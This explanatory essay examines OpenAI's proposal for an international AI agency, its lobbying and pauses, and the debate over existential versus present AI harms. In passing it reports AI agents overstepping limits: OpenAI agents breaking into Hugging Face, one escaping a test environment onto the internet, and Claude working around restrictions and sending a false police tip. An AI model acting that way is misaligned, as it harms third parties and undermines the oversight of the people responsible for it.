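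Political spending by the AI industry as a whole is harder to interpret. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. The total also includes money from Anthropic, which supported candidates who wanted more regulation. Brockman's donation is more telling, although it was personal and so does not prove what OpenAI as a company wanted. Andreessen would have had little reason to share a campaign group with someone building the cartel he had warned about.

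OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published on 3 June 2026, called for a federal framework and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It named the RAISE Act as one of the state laws that Congress should build on. At the time, money from OpenAI's Brockman was helping to oppose the law's sponsor, Bores, who lost about three weeks later.

The announcement did not ask Congress to cancel state laws, as OpenAI's critics might have expected after its request of March 2025. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, encouraged other states to pass laws that matched those of California, New York and Illinois. He listed three essential elements:

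- a published safety framework, with risk assessments;
- reports of serious incidents;
- independent audits.

Lehane warned that anything more risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws, and thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He ultimately wanted "a single national frontier safety regime". Whether that would weaken regulation depends on whether Congress lets states set stricter rules, which he did not discuss.

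By mid-2026, OpenAI supported binding requirements for safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, which it had resisted in 2024 as part of SB 1047. This counts against the simplest version of the delay theory, in which the company opposes every real rule. But OpenAI had accepted only the less burdensome parts of its 2023 proposal. It still did not want a regulator that could stop a release, the power that could hurt it most, and its September proposal for international standards explicitly ruled out licences and approval requirements.

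### The training pauses and the staff statement

OpenAI can point to two occasions when it put itself at a disadvantage by pausing training. It stopped for two weeks in late July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that another agent got out of a test environment and onto the internet on 20 September, and that the company announced a second pause five days later. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

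OpenAI later stressed the competitive disadvantage of its September pause, which lasted 11 days at most. The company also had strong reasons of its own to stop. It had already had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and continuing would have risked further break-ins and lawsuits. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will stop work to repair a known security failure, but it provides little evidence about whether the company would accept an outsider's order to stop when its own managers thought a model was safe.

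The July 2026 staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, is better evidence that OpenAI did not invent the case for international control to suit itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Pachocki from OpenAI; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. These companies compete for customers and staff. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement between such bitter rivals was striking.

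Still, all the signatories named here work for leading developers. If rules kept newcomers out, Anthropic and Google would benefit along with OpenAI. In the statement, the signatories also did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. Signing required little of them, so the statement shows that concern is widespread inside the companies, but not what they would give up.

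### What Altman told staff in October 2026

At a meeting in mid-October, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the race to superintelligence might end in one of three ways, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which relied on two people who knew what he had said. An international body like the IAEA could enforce safety standards on every leading developer. The main laboratories could merge or do their research through one institution, an idea Altman named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Or one company could use self-improving AI to get so far ahead that it could "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals needed.

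Altman preferred the international body and called a single company's victory "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). But he also said that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors while companies and governments tried to coordinate. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a fuller account in Chinese, adds that he wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which of these outcomes to work towards.

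The remarks are second-hand, and Altman must have known they could leak. But he had less to gain from praising regulation to his own staff than to senators, and he still chose the idea he had published in 2023. This makes it less likely that the proposal was only public relations. However, more than three years after the post, OpenAI had still not settled on the agency as its goal.

Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic planned to launch an American industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, around the end of the year, Huxiu reports. It would support independent assessors inside the laboratories and help set up incident reporting, but its founders disagreed about whether it should test models itself. If governments later made its standards compulsory, newcomers would have to meet rules that the three leading companies had written. Andreessen's warning about a cartel would apply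 better to that arrangement than to anything OpenAI proposed in 2023.

Altman's two statements to his staff are compatible if, as he argued in July, no laboratory can easily slow down alone. But that does not explain the campaign against SB 1047, which would have bound Google, Meta and Anthropic as well. The bill would have missed only those competitors that were foreign and did no business in California, and controlling them would take the kind of international agreement OpenAI says it wants.

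## Whether the proposal dwelt on distant risks

Many critics objected more to the dangers OpenAI chose to emphasize than to its motives. OpenAI wrote in the post that the risks of 2023's systems "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies", and that the international agency should focus on existential risk. Critics of such warnings said that the danger was speculative, that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from people AI was already harming, and that regulators should start with those harms.

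The danger looks much closer now than it did in 2023, although nobody has shown that AI could cause extinction. Experiments suggest that the public can worry about present and future harms at once, but legislators are less able to do so. OpenAI had good reasons to keep the agency's powers narrow, but weaker reasons to be so relaxed about the systems it was already selling.

### How distant the danger was

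Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI". They contrasted this with nuclear weapons, whose effects the world had seen at Hiroshima and Nagasaki before governments founded the IAEA. They accepted that AI was harming people, especially minorities and people in developing countries. They also thought that countries could become too dependent on AI for critical infrastructure, but that this would not be catastrophic for humanity.

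OpenAI had called it "conceivable" that by 2033 AI would outperform experts in most domains and match a large corporation's output. Such a hedged forecast is hard to prove wrong, but AI has come much of the way to that level in three and a half years.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic's AI, Claude, found the proof under his guidance, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). AI has also improved quickly at everyday work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable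 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

AI can therefore outdo experts on some of the hardest problems in mathematics and still do worse than a competent freelancer on most jobs. It is even further from running something like a large corporation. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. With more than six years left, OpenAI's forecast looks reasonable and perhaps cautious.

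To cause human extinction, a skilled AI system would also have to act against people's wishes, get past their safeguards and do damage they could not reverse. OpenAI's agents did the first two on a small scale when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. These incidents make loss of control less hypothetical than it was in 2023, but they are poor evidence about whether an AI could overpower everybody.

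People still rely on expert judgement to estimate the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, and nobody can check these estimates against past cases. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. When asked to suppose that AI would one day outperform people at every task, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more.

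In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is around one in 10 million per flight. He thinks a technology that could kill everyone should be at least that safe.

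This rule could seem to forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His is a good argument against waiting for hard evidence, which would come too late in the case of extinction, but it does not show that an inspectorate would reduce the risk. Afina and Lewis also wanted governments to consider the danger, but step by step as evidence came in, so they differ from Price mostly over how fast to act.

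### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Price quotes it, the editors compared talk of an AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

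Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), had been making a similar case for months. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in May 2023 that Gebru's concerns were less "existential" than his own. Gebru and 15 others replied in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023) that the risk was already existential for refugees who lost the right to asylum because of racism in border systems, and for people cut off from financial services by biased software.

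Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" shouted "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, wasted energy, bias and a polluted supply of information, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR listed more harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay their workers. Bender was still making the charge of distraction in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

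Most of these critics were not writing about OpenAI's post. Bender's remark was about a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which Altman signed eight days after the post appeared. But the same argument can fairly be made against the post. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that is mostly sceptical of the distraction charge, allows that a warning could distract if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. OpenAI's post was abstract and mainly about future systems. OpenAI did write that "we must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too", but then likened those risks to the ones people already accepted from the internet.

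In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings change what the public worries about. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

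The items about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same items affected views of immediate harms.

| Experiment | Participants | What people rated | Change in rating | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
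| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| | | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. Only the 0.42-point fall suggests distraction, and it did not appear again in the larger experiment a month later. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

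This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and it reveals little about legislators. A survey respondent can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them, and a ministry that hires specialists in biological weapons may have no money left for specialists in housing discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise treats the effects on funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

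The evidence from what governments did in 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days after Biden signed the order, devoted three of its four round tables on risk to catastrophic dangers. The organisers thought national governments and existing international bodies could deal better with other risks. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the warnings, so the strong version of the distraction argument remains unproven.

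### What the agency should cover

OpenAI argued that the agency should have a narrow remit because weaker systems would otherwise take attention away from the strongest ones. There are also practical reasons for a narrow remit. The United States and China might both want to prevent a superintelligence from escaping control, but they will not agree on what a chatbot may say about Taiwan, and few people would want an international inspectorate to decide. Most present harms also have local remedies, such as a lawyer and a court for someone whom the police wrongly arrest after a face-recognition error.

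The IAEA offers some support for this division, since its inspectors concentrate on diversion to weapons and national regulators handle most of the rest.

The first argument for a wider remit is that present dangers are hard to separate from existential ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems could increase risks that have nothing to do with superintelligence. For example, a convincing fake video might make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, made the same point about climate change, saying that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

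Experts do not agree on a short list of dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by centralised power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. An agency for existential risk might cover weapons and would probably ignore disinformation, but it would have to debate whether to cover centralised power.

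Afina and Lewis preferred two other kinds of institution. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration would require developers to release products in stages, with audits and risk assessments, and so would cover systems already on sale. An international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would collect evidence and advise governments. Neither would need to decide in advance which harms were existential.

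A sensible compromise would let the agency inspect and restrict only the most capable projects, but accept incident reports about any system. The Hugging Face break-in was nowhere near an existential catastrophe, yet an agency that ignored it would have missed one of the best available warnings about losing control of AI agents.

OpenAI's view of present systems is harder to defend. It wrote that "society's likely approaches seem appropriate" for them, without saying what those approaches were, and by 2023 social media had made the internet a discouraging precedent. OpenAI's lobbying to lighten the EU's rules also weakened its case for leaving the harms of present systems to national governments. The company has since changed its position somewhat. In September 2026 Lehane endorsed a California bill requiring risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children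 use, alongside bills on AI auditing and biological threats. He said OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

### Critics who thought the post too mild

Other critics thought OpenAI had understated the danger. In *AI #13* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the post about as good as one could reasonably expect from such a document, but complained that it did not acknowledge how hard the technical problem was. OpenAI had admitted that it did not know how to design a democratic mechanism for controlling superintelligence, and Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody knew how to design a mechanism of any kind.

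He was also unimpressed by the argument that stopping would need "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. He wrote that if carrying on would probably kill everyone, an alternative did not have to be guaranteed to work. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, mocked Altman for calling superintelligence impossible to stop while building it himself. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes a similar point from the opposite side. It argues that if industry leaders really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe out humanity, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments.

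The surveillance claim is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hope that an agency could find every large project by tracking compute and energy. If inspectors could do that, governments could presumably order those projects to stop. A commenter on *Linkpost governance of superintelligence by OpenAI* raised this problem, and another replied that OpenAI must have meant stopping forever rather than slowing down or pausing.

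On that reading, both claims can be true. An agency that inspects large projects deals mostly with companies that want to operate legally and whose buildings are too big to hide, whereas a permanent ban would have to stop everyone, including people with very little equipment.

The longer the ban lasts, the less computing power it may take to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues use a trend in which better methods cut the number of operations needed to a third every year. A good consumer graphics card can sustain roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, that is some 30,000 times what the card can do in a year, but after just under ten years of this trend the card could do the training in a year. If the model needed 100 times as much compute, reaching that point would take about four years more. The trend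 may not last that long, and a single card has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. Still, Scher and colleagues expect ordinary computers to become dangerous eventually if research continues, and they think it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers even if it were possible.

In response, Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research as well as the chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance it, and inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check what those people were doing. They admit that a government could abuse such powers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

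Whether this amounts to a surveillance regime depends partly on how the term is defined. Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that export controls on chips are ordinary enforcement, which governments already use in many industries. A critic commenting on *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* found that sort of reassurance glib, and doubted that tracking methods would protect privacy as well as their supporters hoped. Questioning thousands of scientists about their work, for decades and in every country, would be much closer to what OpenAI described than counting chips at a factory, which seems ordinary.

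But few of OpenAI's critics asked for a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues want a halt that ends when researchers know how to make a superintelligence safe, even if that takes decades. In 2023 OpenAI argued against stopping development but didn't discuss a temporary halt. Its own proposal to limit the yearly growth of AI capability would have needed much of the same machinery as a halt. By September 2026 it wanted international standards for "when and how development should slow or stop", as Lehane put it. The company now accepts that governments might be able to stop development for a while. Tracking compute is most likely to work before the necessary equipment becomes small and cheap.
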